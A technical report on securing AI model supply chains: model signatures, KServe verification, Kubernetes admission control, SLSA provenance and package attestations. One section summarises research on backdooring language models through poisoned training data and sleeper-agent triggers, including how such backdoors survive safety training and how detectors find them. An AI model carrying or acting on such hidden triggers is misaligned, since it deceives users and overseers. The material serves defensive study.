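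Kliukovkin points out that an attacker can also substitute a different model signed by the same identity, because a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". If a publisher uses one certificate or email address for its whole catalog, the attacker has many models to choose from and could, for example, replace a large model with a small, weak one. The verification commands that IBM and NVIDIA publish specify the signer but not the name or version of the model.

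Kliukovkin's design for KServe would also check the model's name and, where available, its version against the signed statement. OMS has a section for extra fields such as the version, but Maruseac and colleagues listed support for it as future work in June 2025. Until signers routinely include versions, the company can record the digest of the manifest it has approved. An older model would then fail the check because its manifest has a different digest. As with a pinned commit, someone has to update the record for each new release.

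The company can't tell from a recorded digest whether the model it approved has become out of date. Even if the developer withdrew that version last week, the old signature will still verify. An attacker can exploit this by blocking news of updates, which security engineers call a freeze attack. Software update systems such as The Update Framework deal with it by having the publisher regularly sign a short-lived list of current versions. The client treats an expired list as a sign that something is wrong. Kliukovkin leaves freshness as an open question for models, so for now the company has to follow the developer's announcements itself.

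### Whether the signer's process was sound

A signature protects a model only from the moment of signing. Google recommends signing models, but says the guarantee holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that model providers and their signing machines are secure.

An insider can tamper with a model before it is signed. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. Checking the model again before each use would catch changes made after signing, but not sabotage before it.

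The later a model is signed, the more people and machines have already handled the weights, and the less the company can infer from the signature about the training run. Sigstore proposes that the training job sign the model as soon as it finishes, which leaves little time for tampering. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after it has trained, optimized and packaged the model. In the Kaggle design, the hub signs the model at upload.

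Nesbitt reports that the first malicious Ultralytics releases in December 2024 came from the project's real workflow and had valid attestations (signed statements about their origin). Attackers uploaded the later releases with a stolen token, and those had no attestations. The attestations didn't stop the first attack, but their presence or absence helped investigators work out how each release had been published. A registry's own signature would not have helped them, because a registry signs a release published with a stolen token just as it signs a genuine one.

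### Hidden behavior from training

A model can also be harmful even if everyone who trained or signed it was honest. Developers train large models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. A backdoor is a behavior that the model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can try to plant one by publishing documents and waiting for the developer to collect them.

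In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published measurements of how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and answer normally otherwise.

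The attack did not work reliably with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's roughly 12 billion training tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they made up about 420,000 of roughly 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. The attack worked as well on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training data was less than a twentieth as large.

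Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. One person could write 250, but would still have to get them into the developer's training set.

Gibberish is a nuisance but easy to notice, and the study doesn't show whether so few documents could plant a subtler backdoor, such as one that makes the model write deliberately flawed code. The largest model tested was also much smaller than the example company's, and later training may weaken a backdoor. Still, the result undermines the hope that larger training sets reduce the danger. A signature check can't catch this kind of attack, because the backdoor is already in the weights before anyone computes a digest.

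Detecting backdoors in a model remains unreliable. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior, and training against examples of bad conduct taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. Anthropic then found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, so the result may not hold for one that an attacker designed to avoid detection.

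*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a different approach, a scanner that doesn't require knowing the trigger. Models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data and tests them as possible triggers. It needs access to the weights, which the example company has, and it works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. A backdoor that produces varied but subtly flawed code would be harder to find.

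*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who can read the weights won't find it. A clean scan therefore can't rule out a backdoor when the developer is the suspect. The proof doesn't show that 250 web documents could create such a backdoor.

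The company can scan a model before signing it for its own use. If the model passes, the company should record that it passed the scan, not that it is clean. Restricting the model's access to tools and customer records also reduces the harm it can do if triggered.

### Signed records of training

One response to these gaps is to sign the model's history as well as its files. Atlas, a framework by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), collects signed records from each stage of a model's life. According to Kliukovkin, it uses transparency logs and trusted hardware (processors that can produce signed reports of which software they ran).

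The records form a chain. One might show that a job filtered a set of web pages and produced a dataset with a certain digest. The next would show that a training program read a dataset with that digest and produced weights with another digest, which should match the one in the model's manifest. If someone altered the weights between training and signing, the signature would still be valid, but the digests would not match. The records would also reveal an undeclared extra round of training, as long as the training system records every run.

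The record helps much less against poisoned data. If the 250 documents are in the dataset, the dataset's digest includes them and the record is still accurate. The record becomes useful later, when someone discovers that a source was poisoned and developers can search for every model that used it. Without these records, the example company would have to ask each developer and rely on the answer.

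These records also need a firm link to the model's signature. In a GitHub issue, the developer ralphbean lists three separate kinds of statement that may accompany a model: its OMS signature, its build provenance and its bill of materials. All three can use the same format, but ralphbean asks whether the signature should include digests of the other two. If it doesn't, an attacker might be able to remove an unfavorable record without affecting the signature.

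A more basic objection is that signed training records still require outsiders to trust whoever signs them. With ordinary software, an outsider can sometimes rebuild a program from its source and compare the result byte for byte. Large training runs seldom allow this. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Accelerators working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and over a long run these differences grow until the weights are different. An outsider who repeats the training and gets a different digest therefore still can't tell whether the record is true.

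The objection holds for records backed only by the developer's signature. It is weaker for records backed by trusted hardware, because a developer who wanted to fake one would also have to defeat the processor's protections. But anyone relying on such a record also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Training can sometimes be repeated exactly. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer log its rounding decisions so that a checker could follow them. They exactly reproduced the training of an image classifier and the small language model GPT-2 across different types of NVIDIA processor. Repeating the run for a 70-billion-parameter model would still require the developer's data and about as much computing power as the original, which few outsiders have.

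Some parts of a record can be checked without trusting the developer. Gan and Ghodsi's system can compute a digest for each layer of a model as well as for the whole. If a developer claims to have adapted a public model by changing only its last few layers, anyone with both versions can compare the digests to check that the other layers are identical. This doesn't show what the changed layers learned, but the company can see which layers it needs to examine.

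Training records are most useful to the example company when it does the training itself. If it adapts the public model to its own support conversations, it knows which data it used, controls the machines and signs the record for its own later use. It doesn't have to trust an outside signer for that stage, though it still depends on the public weights it started from.

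## Where in the serving stack to check the model

A signature protects customers only if some program checks it before the model starts answering them. Kubernetes has a standard place to check container images, called admission control. Before the cluster accepts a pod, it sends the pod's specification to programs that can approve, change or refuse it. Such a program can look up the signature on each image and refuse the pod if any image lacks one from an approved signer.

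In the example stack, admission control can protect the inference server's code but not its weights, because the storage initializer downloads them only after the cluster has admitted the pod. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, from the container registry project Harbor, describes the same gap, in which companies that run AI on Kubernetes manage their model files less carefully than their software.

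An admission program could find the digest of the file currently in the bucket and write it into the specification. Somebody could still replace the file before it is downloaded, so the digest helps only if another program compares it with the downloaded file.

### Four ways to deliver a model

Kliukovkin compares four ways for KServe to bring a model to an inference server. Three package the model's files as a container image, so a registry can store and distribute them like software.

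| Method | Address | Who downloads the model | Machine keeps a copy for later pods | Admission check can cover the bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | oci:// | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume | oci+native:// | Kubernetes' agent on the machine, through the runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image fetched by the initializer | oci+fetch:// | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Object storage or model hub | s3://, gs://, hf:// | Storage initializer | No | No |

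A sidecar is an extra container that runs beside the inference server and, in this case, shares the model's files with it. An image volume doesn't need the extra container because Kubernetes mounts the image directly as a read-only disk. *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes proposal for this feature, gives model weights as one use, since a team can deliver them through a registry without building them into the server's image. Image volumes have been on by default since Kubernetes 1.35.

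With a sidecar or an image volume, the pod's specification lists the model as an image. If it includes the image's digest, an admission program that approves the digest in effect approves the model's bytes. With oci+fetch, the model is also an image in a registry, but its address appears only in the storage initializer's arguments, where admission tools don't recognize it. KServe's own code fetches the image after those tools have finished, so packaging a model as an image isn't enough to bring it under admission control.

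The example company could check the developer's signature once, on a build machine, then package the weights as an image and sign that image with its own key. Each pod would mount the image by digest. If the company keeps its weights in the bucket instead, it has to check them during or after the download.

### What checking costs

Operators might skip a check that delays every new pod, so Kliukovkin measured the delay in a July 2026 study. The tests ran on a single-node cluster on one rented cloud machine with 32 GB of memory. The registry and object storage ran alongside the cluster so that the wider internet wouldn't affect the results. The test models were 2, 14 and 140 GB, each made of random data plus a tiny working model that the server could load.

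Downloading 140 GB without any check took 37 minutes. Computing a SHA-256 digest during the download changed that by less than 0.1%. Computing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53.4%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again. For a 14 GB file, which fitted in memory, the separate pass added only 7%.

These percentages depend on the hardware. Nearly all of the extra time comes from the disk, which could move 125 MiB a second and so needs 18 minutes to read 140 GB. The download was slow by data center standards, at about 63 MB a second. A processor can easily hash data at that speed, but it may not keep up with a much faster connection. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing an 8.6 GB model on a processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the method. The slowest method therefore hashed about 330 MB a second, and a 10 Gbit/s connection can deliver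 nearly four times that. Large models usually come in many files, so the company could hash several at once on different processor cores.

The study didn't time the signature check. The check doesn't take longer for larger models, but keyless signatures can require contact with outside services.

Kliukovkin also compared the delivery methods themselves, measuring the time from creating a pod to its first answer. These are the results for the 140 GB model:

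| | Object storage | Image volume |
|---|---|---|
| First pod on the machine | 38.6 minutes | 76.4 minutes |
| Later pod on the same machine | 40.7 minutes | 11.7 seconds |

The first image pull takes about twice as long as a plain download because the runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it to a second location. Later pods reuse the unpacked copy, while the object storage method downloads everything again. The two rows add up to 79.3 minutes for object storage and 76.6 for the image volume, so the image volume takes less total time by the second pod. A company that wants to scale quickly therefore has a reason to choose the image volume, which admission control can check, even if it cares little about signatures.

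The comparison leaves out KServe's optional model cache, which can copy models from object storage to chosen machines in advance. The cache would probably remove much of the image volume's speed advantage. The study also didn't cover several machines pulling from one registry, or the time needed to load a large model into accelerators. At 140 GB, the storage initializer ran out of memory and failed until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit. These failures made some object storage runs much slower than the median.

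Kliukovkin wrote the code for oci+native and oci+fetch and the proposal below, and so isn't a neutral judge of them. But the test software and raw data are public, so others can repeat the measurements.

### The proposal for KServe

The storage initializer is the only part of KServe through which every downloaded byte passes. KServe already uses it to decrypt confidential models, and Kliukovkin proposes checking signatures and digests there too. For the example company, the check would work like this:

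1. The company's engineers add the model's expected digest to its specification, or the required signer and the model's name, or all of these.
2. The storage initializer downloads the files and computes their digests as they arrive.
3. It compares the results with the expected digest. If the specification requires a signature, it also checks that the signature is valid, that it comes from the required signer and that it names the right model.
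4. If every check passes, the initializer exits normally and the inference server starts. If any check fails, the initializer exits with an error and the server never starts.

The expected digest would cover the manifest, which lists the file digests. Engineers have to update the expected digest for each release, while a rule about the signer can stay the same. Requiring the model's name guards against a swap for another model by the same signer, and requiring its version, where the signature includes one, guards against a rollback.

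The proposal has two modes. In enforce mode, the pod doesn't start if the digest is wrong, the signature is missing, the checking program crashes or the initializer can't reach the service that supplies trusted keys. In warn mode, the pod starts anyway, and KServe records the failed check in the model's status, an event log and a metric.

Warn mode helps a company find unsigned models before switching to enforcement. It gives no protection, because a tampered model can serve customers before anyone reads the warning. Kliukovkin therefore wants companies to use it only for a limited time. An administrator could set the mode for the whole cluster and make exceptions for individual namespaces, but the teams working in those namespaces couldn't change the mode themselves.

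KServe doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. It was still under review in July 2026, and there has been no public sign of a decision since. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) covers an April release that apparently predates the proposal, and it lists no model verification. Until KServe adopts the proposal, a company that serves models from a bucket needs either its own download program that checks the files or a separate tool that checks them after download.

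### Tools for checking models and images

Sigstore's model-validation operator is one such separate tool. An operator is a program that automates a task in a Kubernetes cluster. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, this one watches for new pods with a particular label and adds an init container to each. The init container must finish before the main program starts, and it checks the model's signature on the mounted disk. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start.

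The company uses a separate configuration object to specify the location of the model and its signature, and the expected signer and identity provider. The version that Sigstore describes allows only one such object per namespace, which is awkward for a team that serves models from several developers.

Kliukovkin points out that the operator works with any serving platform but doesn't account for how KServe downloads models. In the example stack, its init container has to run after the storage initializer, or the disk will be empty. Because the init container reads the files after the download, a large model will probably incur a delay like the one Kliukovkin measured for a separate pass. The operator also can't pin a digest, so it can't by itself hold a pod to one approved version.

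A bigger weakness is that the operator checks only labeled pods. If an engineer forgets the label, the pod starts with no check and no error. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. The company can fix this with an admission rule that rejects any inference pod without the label.

Sigstore described the operator as alpha software. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists it among features that the company doesn't recommend for production, and Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:4276* (2026) still described it as a preview in March.

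Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller are more established, but they check images, so they suit the sidecar and image volume methods and can't check weights in a bucket. According to Kyverno's *Image Validating Policy*, the tool finds images in pods automatically, but an administrator has to write an expression to locate them in other kinds of objects. Kliukovkin writes that both tools also need custom configuration to find an image mounted as a volume. Without it, a cluster could verify the inference server's image but not the model's image in the same specification.

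Signature support also depends on how a team packages its model. Registries can store OCI artifacts, a more general format than container images. CNCF's *How OCI Artifacts Will Drive Future AI Use Cases* (2025) noted that Sigstore signature checks for them were not yet fully supported, so the company should confirm that its tools can verify signatures for the format it has chosen.

Whether the tools deny by default depends on their settings. The policy-controller rejects an image that matches none of its policies, and an image that matches several must satisfy all of them, according to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. But the controller checks images only in namespaces that an administrator has labeled, as described in Sigstore's installation guide, so a new namespace starts out unprotected. Each policy can be set to enforce or warn, and enforce is the default, according to VMware.

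A sample policy in CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno Release 1.14* (2025) denies pods whose images lack a valid signature, but it also sets "failurePolicy: Ignore" and a timeout of 20 seconds. If Kyverno is down or takes longer than that to respond, Kubernetes admits the pod. Changing "Ignore" to "Fail" would block the pod instead, but then no new pods could start while Kyverno is down.

The company should test that the check can reject a model, whichever tool it uses. It can change one byte in a test copy of the model, or leave the copy unsigned, and confirm that the pod doesn't start.

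### Checking in accelerator memory

Checking files on disk does not detect changes made to the weights as they move to the accelerators. Some systems send the weights directly from storage to accelerator memory, bypassing the CPU, so the CPU cannot hash them on the way. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to hash the weights on the accelerator after they arrive.

An ordinary hash processes a file sequentially, which makes poor use of an accelerator's thousands of parallel units. Sentry divides the weights into 8,192-byte blocks, hashes many blocks at once and combines the hashes in pairs, as Sigstore's log does with its entries. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card, its fastest version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU-based method.

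The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, with the SHA-3 hash function. If the processor's 26-second time was also for this case, Sentry took about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, which modern processors have special instructions for, the speedup was at most 30 times on that card and 52 times on an A100, a data center accelerator.

GPT2-XL has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB in the tests, so the example company's 140 GB model is about 16 times as large. Sentry's fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL. A simpler version doubled the memory required by copying all the weights into one continuous block, which would be impractical for the company's model.

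Sentry's digests also don't match the file digests in an ordinary model signature, because Sentry hashes the weights in accelerator memory, so the signer has to use Sentry's method too. Inference servers often merge, split or compress arrays of weights while loading them, and any of these changes would alter Sentry's digest. The configuration files and chat template need a separate check because they never become arrays of weights.

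Spoczynski and Melara (2025), two researchers at Intel, propose a similar system for Intel accelerators in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They put the improvement for a 100 GB model at "minutes to seconds", which is too loose to compare with Sentry's measurements. Seconds are at least physically possible, since the example model would take 4.4 seconds to transfer at the 32 GB/s they give for the connection between processor and accelerator.

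Spoczynski and Melara mainly aim to remove the time between checking the weights and using them. Their sample code for loading a PyTorch model doesn't do this, because it hashes the file and then opens it again to load the model. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads. If the caller supplies no signers' keys, the code also marks any file as verified, because it never compares the digest with an expected value. A safer loader would read the file once, then check and load the same bytes.

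For the example company, hashing during the download is simpler because it works with ordinary file signatures. Hashing on the accelerator is more attractive when a machine loads a model from a fast local disk, because checking the model on the processor could take longer than loading it.

### Changes after the check

Kliukovkin's design checks the weights once, before the inference server starts. The files then stay on a disk volume that the pod's containers can share. The server can only read them, but a malicious sidecar or a person with permission to run commands inside the pod could change them.

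Once the server has loaded the weights into accelerator memory, changing the files normally has no effect on its answers. But if the server crashes, Kubernetes restarts its container without running the storage initializer again, so the server loads whatever is on the disk. An attacker with write access could therefore wait until the check has passed, change the weight files and make the server crash.

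The company can reduce this risk by giving no other container write access to the volume and letting very few people run commands in inference pods. It could also have the server's startup script check the digests again before every load. That would catch the changed files, but checking 140 GB on a disk like the one in the study would add about 20 minutes to each restart.

Kubernetes mounts image volumes as read-only and doesn't allow programs to run from them (Kubernetes, 2024), so a compromised sidecar can't alter the weights through the mount. Someone with full control of the machine could still change the runtime's stored copy or the weights in memory.

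Kliukovkin mentions a prototype of the model-validation operator that keeps checking the files from a sidecar. This could detect a change that an init container misses, but the server might load the altered files before the next check finishes.

### Removing the check

An attacker who controls the bucket can delete the model's signature as easily as change its weights. If the checking program accepted unsigned models, deleting the signature would defeat it, so in enforce mode it must treat a missing signature as a failure. The signature requirement must also be kept outside the bucket, in the specification or a cluster-wide policy, where the attacker can't remove it.

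An attacker who can edit the specification can also remove the verification settings, pin the digest of a malicious model or name a different signer. With the model-validation operator, deleting the label might be enough to skip verification. Kliukovkin leaves it to the cluster's access controls to stop this attacker.

The company can still divide that power between people. The serving team could edit model specifications while a separate security team controls the list of approved signers and an admission rule that requires enforce mode. An attacker with a serving engineer's account could then choose among approved models but couldn't introduce an unsigned one. The security team could limit that choice too by controlling the list of approved digests, but it would have to update the list for every release.

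### Outages from failing closed

Failing closed gives an attacker a way to cause an outage. Whoever controls the bucket can stop new pods from starting by changing one byte of the weights. Pods that have already loaded the model keep running, so customers may notice nothing until load rises or a machine fails. The initializer can't confirm a file's digest until it has the whole file, so a pod may spend more than half an hour downloading the model before it fails. Kubernetes will then usually try again.

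Kliukovkin accepts this as the right tradeoff. The attacker gains little from it, since someone who can alter the weights can usually delete them, which stops new pods even without a check. The company can prepare for both alteration and deletion by keeping a second verified copy in storage that uses different credentials. With image volumes, machines that have already pulled the image can usually start new pods from their own copy while the registry is unavailable.

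Faults in the checking system can stop new pods from starting even when nobody has attacked the model. Keyless verification may depend on Sigstore's public services, which a cluster cut off from the internet can't reach. Kliukovkin's design lets such clusters use long-lived keys or certificates with a private list of trusted signers. The company then has to protect those keys and replace certificates before they expire, because in enforce mode an expired certificate could also keep new pods from starting.

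## Signed release pipelines and build provenance

A cluster can check an image's signature before it starts a pod, but that check offers little protection if the pipeline that produced the image signs anything it is given. A release pipeline is the series of steps that turns source code into a published artifact. People review a change, a build system packages the code, and an automated job signs the result and uploads it. The example company depends on the gateway project's pipeline, which publishes the package, and on its own, which builds the container image.

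When people call a release "signed" or "verified", they may mean any of four claims:

| Claim | Usual evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact is unaltered | A digest from a trustworthy source | The original was already malicious |
| It came from this publisher | A signature, or a record of who uploaded it | A thief has the publisher's credentials |
| This system built it from this source | Build provenance | The source contains malicious code |
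| The right people approved the change | A record of review | The reviewers missed something or colluded |

### Signing images with cosign

Cosign is Sigstore's command-line tool for signing container images. It signs the image's digest and stores the signature in the registry beside the image. In an automated pipeline, it usually uses a short-lived certificate instead of a long-lived key. The certificate identifies a workflow, which is a file of instructions run by an automation service such as GitHub Actions.

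Cosign checks a signature against identities that the consumer lists (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*), so the company has to specify which workflow it expects. It should also verify and deploy the image by digest instead of by tag, as the practitioner's guide *Verified Builds* advises.

### Publishing to PyPI without a stored token

Maintainers used to create a PyPI token and store it in their build system, where it worked until somebody revoked it. Trusted Publishing replaces the stored token:

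1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the project.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which compares it with the registration.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a short-lived upload token, and the workflow publishes the package.

An attacker can use a stolen long-lived token months later, while a short-lived one has to be used right away, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. But malicious code running inside the workflow can still use the workflow's identity, as happened in the TanStack attack on npm. PyPI also recommends requiring a person to approve each release on GitHub. This doesn't help much against a stolen maintainer account if the maintainer who started the release can also approve it.

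Projects that use Trusted Publishing usually get attestations without extra work, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024). PyPI (2024) says it verifies each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* distinguishes Publish attestations, which identify the trusted publisher that uploaded the file, from provenance attestations, which describe the build. A Publish attestation alone doesn't rule out a workflow that uploads a file somebody built elsewhere.

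### A provenance record for the gateway image

Build provenance usually takes the form of an in-toto statement, which has three parts. The subject lists the artifacts and their digests, the predicate type says what kind of claim follows, and the predicate contains the claim. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open specification, defines the predicate for builds. A shortened record for the company's gateway image could look like this, with invented names and digests:

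```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "example-co/gateway-image",
    "digest": {"sha256": "5e7a..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "slsa-provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "github-workflow/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "example-co/gateway",
          "path": "release.yml",
          "ref": "refs/heads/main"
        }
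      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "example-co/gateway",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "7c19..."}
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "github-hosted"}
    }
  }
}
```

The external parameters in a provenance record are the choices that someone outside the build service could make, so the consumer has to check them. The dependencies include the exact commit, and the builder is the service that ran the build. The signature and its certificate are in the envelope around the record, so the signer isn't listed in the record itself.

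### The consumer's rule

Following the verification advice in SLSA's *Build*, the company could accept a gateway image only if all of these hold:

1. The signature on the record is valid, and the signer is the company's build workflow.
2. The digest in the record matches the image that the pod would run.
3. The builder is one that the company accepts for this signer.
4. The build type, source repository, workflow and branch are the expected ones.
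5. The record contains no external parameters that the rule doesn't recognize.

The third condition pairs builders with signers because GitHub, for example, may vouch for builds on its own service but not for builds on Google's.

Suppose all the company's teams build their images through one shared workflow, which has its own repository. Santos-Grueiro explains that the certificate then lists the shared workflow as the signer. Every team's images therefore have the same signer. An attacker who has stolen an engineer's account can't change the gateway's main branch but can create a new repository, copy the gateway's code there, add a package that steals provider keys, run the shared workflow and push the result under the gateway image's name.

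| Check | Rule requires | Genuine image | Attacker's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Signer | Shared build workflow | Shared build workflow | Shared build workflow |
| Digest | Matches the image | Matches | Matches |
| Builder | GitHub-hosted | GitHub-hosted | GitHub-hosted |
| Source repository | example-co/gateway | example-co/gateway | example-co/gateway-test |
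| Workflow | release.yml | release.yml | try.yml |
| Branch | main | main | main |
| Decision | | Allow | Deny |

A tool that checks only the signature and signer would accept both images. The certificate also records the source repository in a separate field, but that helps only if the consumer's tool compares the field with the expected value.

The rule assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish images but can't write to the gateway's repository. It also gives little assurance about the packages inside the image. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, so the company's record could be accurate in every field while the image contains a malicious gateway package from PyPI. The build machine has to check those packages when it downloads them.

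### What each SLSA level rules out

SLSA's current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and added a track for source code to the existing one for builds (SLSA (2025) announced the release). The table condenses the levels in SLSA's *Build* and SLSA's *Source*:

| Level | Main requirement | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A provenance record exists | Some honest mistakes, such as building the wrong commit | Forgery, which is trivial |
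| Build 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the record | Altering the artifact after the build | Tampering during the build |
| Build 3 | Builds can't influence one another or reach the signing keys | Most tampering during the build | A compromised build service, or malicious source |
| Source 1 | Version control | Confusion about which code a version contains | Rewritten history |
| Source 2 | Permanent history, with records of who changed what | Rewriting history unnoticed | Changes that break the project's own rules |
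| Source 3 | The platform enforces the project's rules on protected branches | Skipping those rules unnoticed | Rules that let one person act alone |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to each change | A harmful change by one person | Collusion or careless review |

SLSA levels help only consumers who check the evidence. Under SLSA's verification advice, consumers decide how far to trust each builder, so a project can't earn level 3 by claiming it in its own provenance record.

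The attacks described earlier fall under different tracks. The TanStack attackers read an identity token from the build machine's memory, and Build 3 aims to keep signing material out of reach of build steps. Tensorlake's malicious code was already on the main branch when the release workflow ran, so no build level would have helped. Source 4 would probably have stopped an attacker with a single stolen account from adding it.

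For two-person approval, the reviewers must approve the final version, so the author can't add a line after the review. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another. A project may exempt a trusted robot, such as a program that updates dependencies, as long as no single person can control the robot's identity or code. This exemption matters because the malicious Xinference releases came from a commit by the project's automated account. A project with a single maintainer can't reach Source 4.

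The specification defines Source 4, but its list of values for reporting a source level stops at 3. A company that wants to require two-person approval may therefore have to look for evidence of that approval in another field of the record.

None of the current SLSA levels covers tampering with the build machines. A SLSA draft would address this with a hardware-backed check that compares a machine's state at startup with known good values.

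### Rebuilding a package to check it

Anyone relying on provenance has to trust the build service. A reproducible build offers a separate check, because a second party can repeat it and get the same bytes. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) adds that outsiders must first find out which source, tools and instructions the publisher used. It calls a build verifiable if outsiders can recover this information from public records.

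To see how often a published package can be reproduced from its source, researchers wrote a program that looks up the source, rebuilds the package with the standard tools and compares the result with the published file. They ran it on 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. A match could be exact or allow differences in archive details and in files that don't affect execution.

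For PyPI packages without attestations, the program reached the comparison stage in 49.1% of cases, and 64.6% of those matched, for an overall match rate of about 32%. A better tool might match more packages, but the sample excluded packages with no link to public source code, so the rate for all of PyPI could also be lower.

Many mismatches had harmless causes. One package was built with version 3.2.3 of a code generator, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6 and produced different files. Using the source recorded in the provenance instead of guessing it raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points on the same set of attested PyPI packages. Some records listed the commit that triggered the workflow, which was the wrong one because the workflow then edited the source.

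Packages with compiled code matched far less often than pure Python ones. This is a problem for inference servers such as vLLM, which include compiled code for accelerators. The company can make its own image more likely to match by pinning the version of every build tool.

Rebuilding from source would probably have exposed the fake mistralai release, which had no matching source. It would not have exposed the Tensorlake release, because the source itself was malicious and rebuilding it produces the same package.

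### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google was early in refusing to run code that hadn't gone through the required steps. Google (2019) announced a white paper on Binary Authorization for Borg, the check used in BeyondProd's deployment step. Borg runs Google's jobs across its machines. Some of the ideas in Binary Authorization later went into SLSA.

According to an updated description from Google, dated May 2024, when someone submits a job, Borg's controller checks that it meets the policy for its service before issuing the certificate the job needs to talk to other services. The check applies even if the person is authorized to deploy. By default, the code needs a signed build record and, generally, a second engineer's review, as described earlier for BeyondProd. Settings such as command-line arguments go through the same review, so an engineer can't change a program's behavior by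 starting it with a different option.

In an emergency, an engineer can override the check by giving a reason. The system logs the code and notifies both the central security team and the service's owners. A separate process checks running jobs against the latest policies at least once a day. The example company could copy this arrangement, since an override that alerts people is better than engineers switching off admission control during an outage.

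The policy has two gaps that matter for AI. Google says it often lacks the same review controls for each change outside developers make to open-source code. It also says human review before deployment doesn't suit some work, "notably iterative development of machine learning code", and that other controls compensate. In its description, Google doesn't list these controls or say whether model-serving code falls under the exception. Model-serving code that runs on Borg and handles user data should come under the ordinary policy.

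Lees and Chuvakin (2025) confirm that Google still uses Binary Authorization. Other leading AI laboratories don't appear to have published a comparable account for their serving code. Block, a payments company, has described checking image signatures and attestations at admission to its Kubernetes clusters, so the approach isn't limited to companies with Google's infrastructure.

### Who signs and who checks

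The share of software with attestations depends on what one counts. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation, that over 20% of uploads came through trusted publishers, and that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishers. Solarin and colleagues counted each package once, by its latest release, and found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across their four registries. Active projects upload more often, which would explain much of the gap. Santos-Grueiro found that 40% of sampled PyPI packages had at least one release with attestations, but the sample included only packages with regular releases.

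Far fewer consumers check attestations. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, neither pip nor uv, the two main Python installers, verified them during installation as of May 2026. *PEP 740*, the Python standard behind attestations, makes no recommendation on whether installers should verify them. A newer format for lock files, which list the exact packages a project uses, can record each package's publisher, but for now a person has to notice when the publisher changes or disappears.

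The best evidence on automatic checking comes from pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages. It has an optional setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned the setting on, and tested it on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. The setting blocked 16 installs in the popular group and 76 in the recently updated group. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 blocked installs in the popular group.

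The setting can catch an attack only if the package previously had such evidence. In a survey of npm advisories, 17.5% of the 1,654 attacked packages did. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted publishers, and the setting flagged none of them.

### If nobody verifies

Critics say signing is wasted effort if nobody verifies the signatures. According to SLSA's own guidance, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". An attacker with a stolen PyPI token can upload a package without an attestation, and most installers will accept it.

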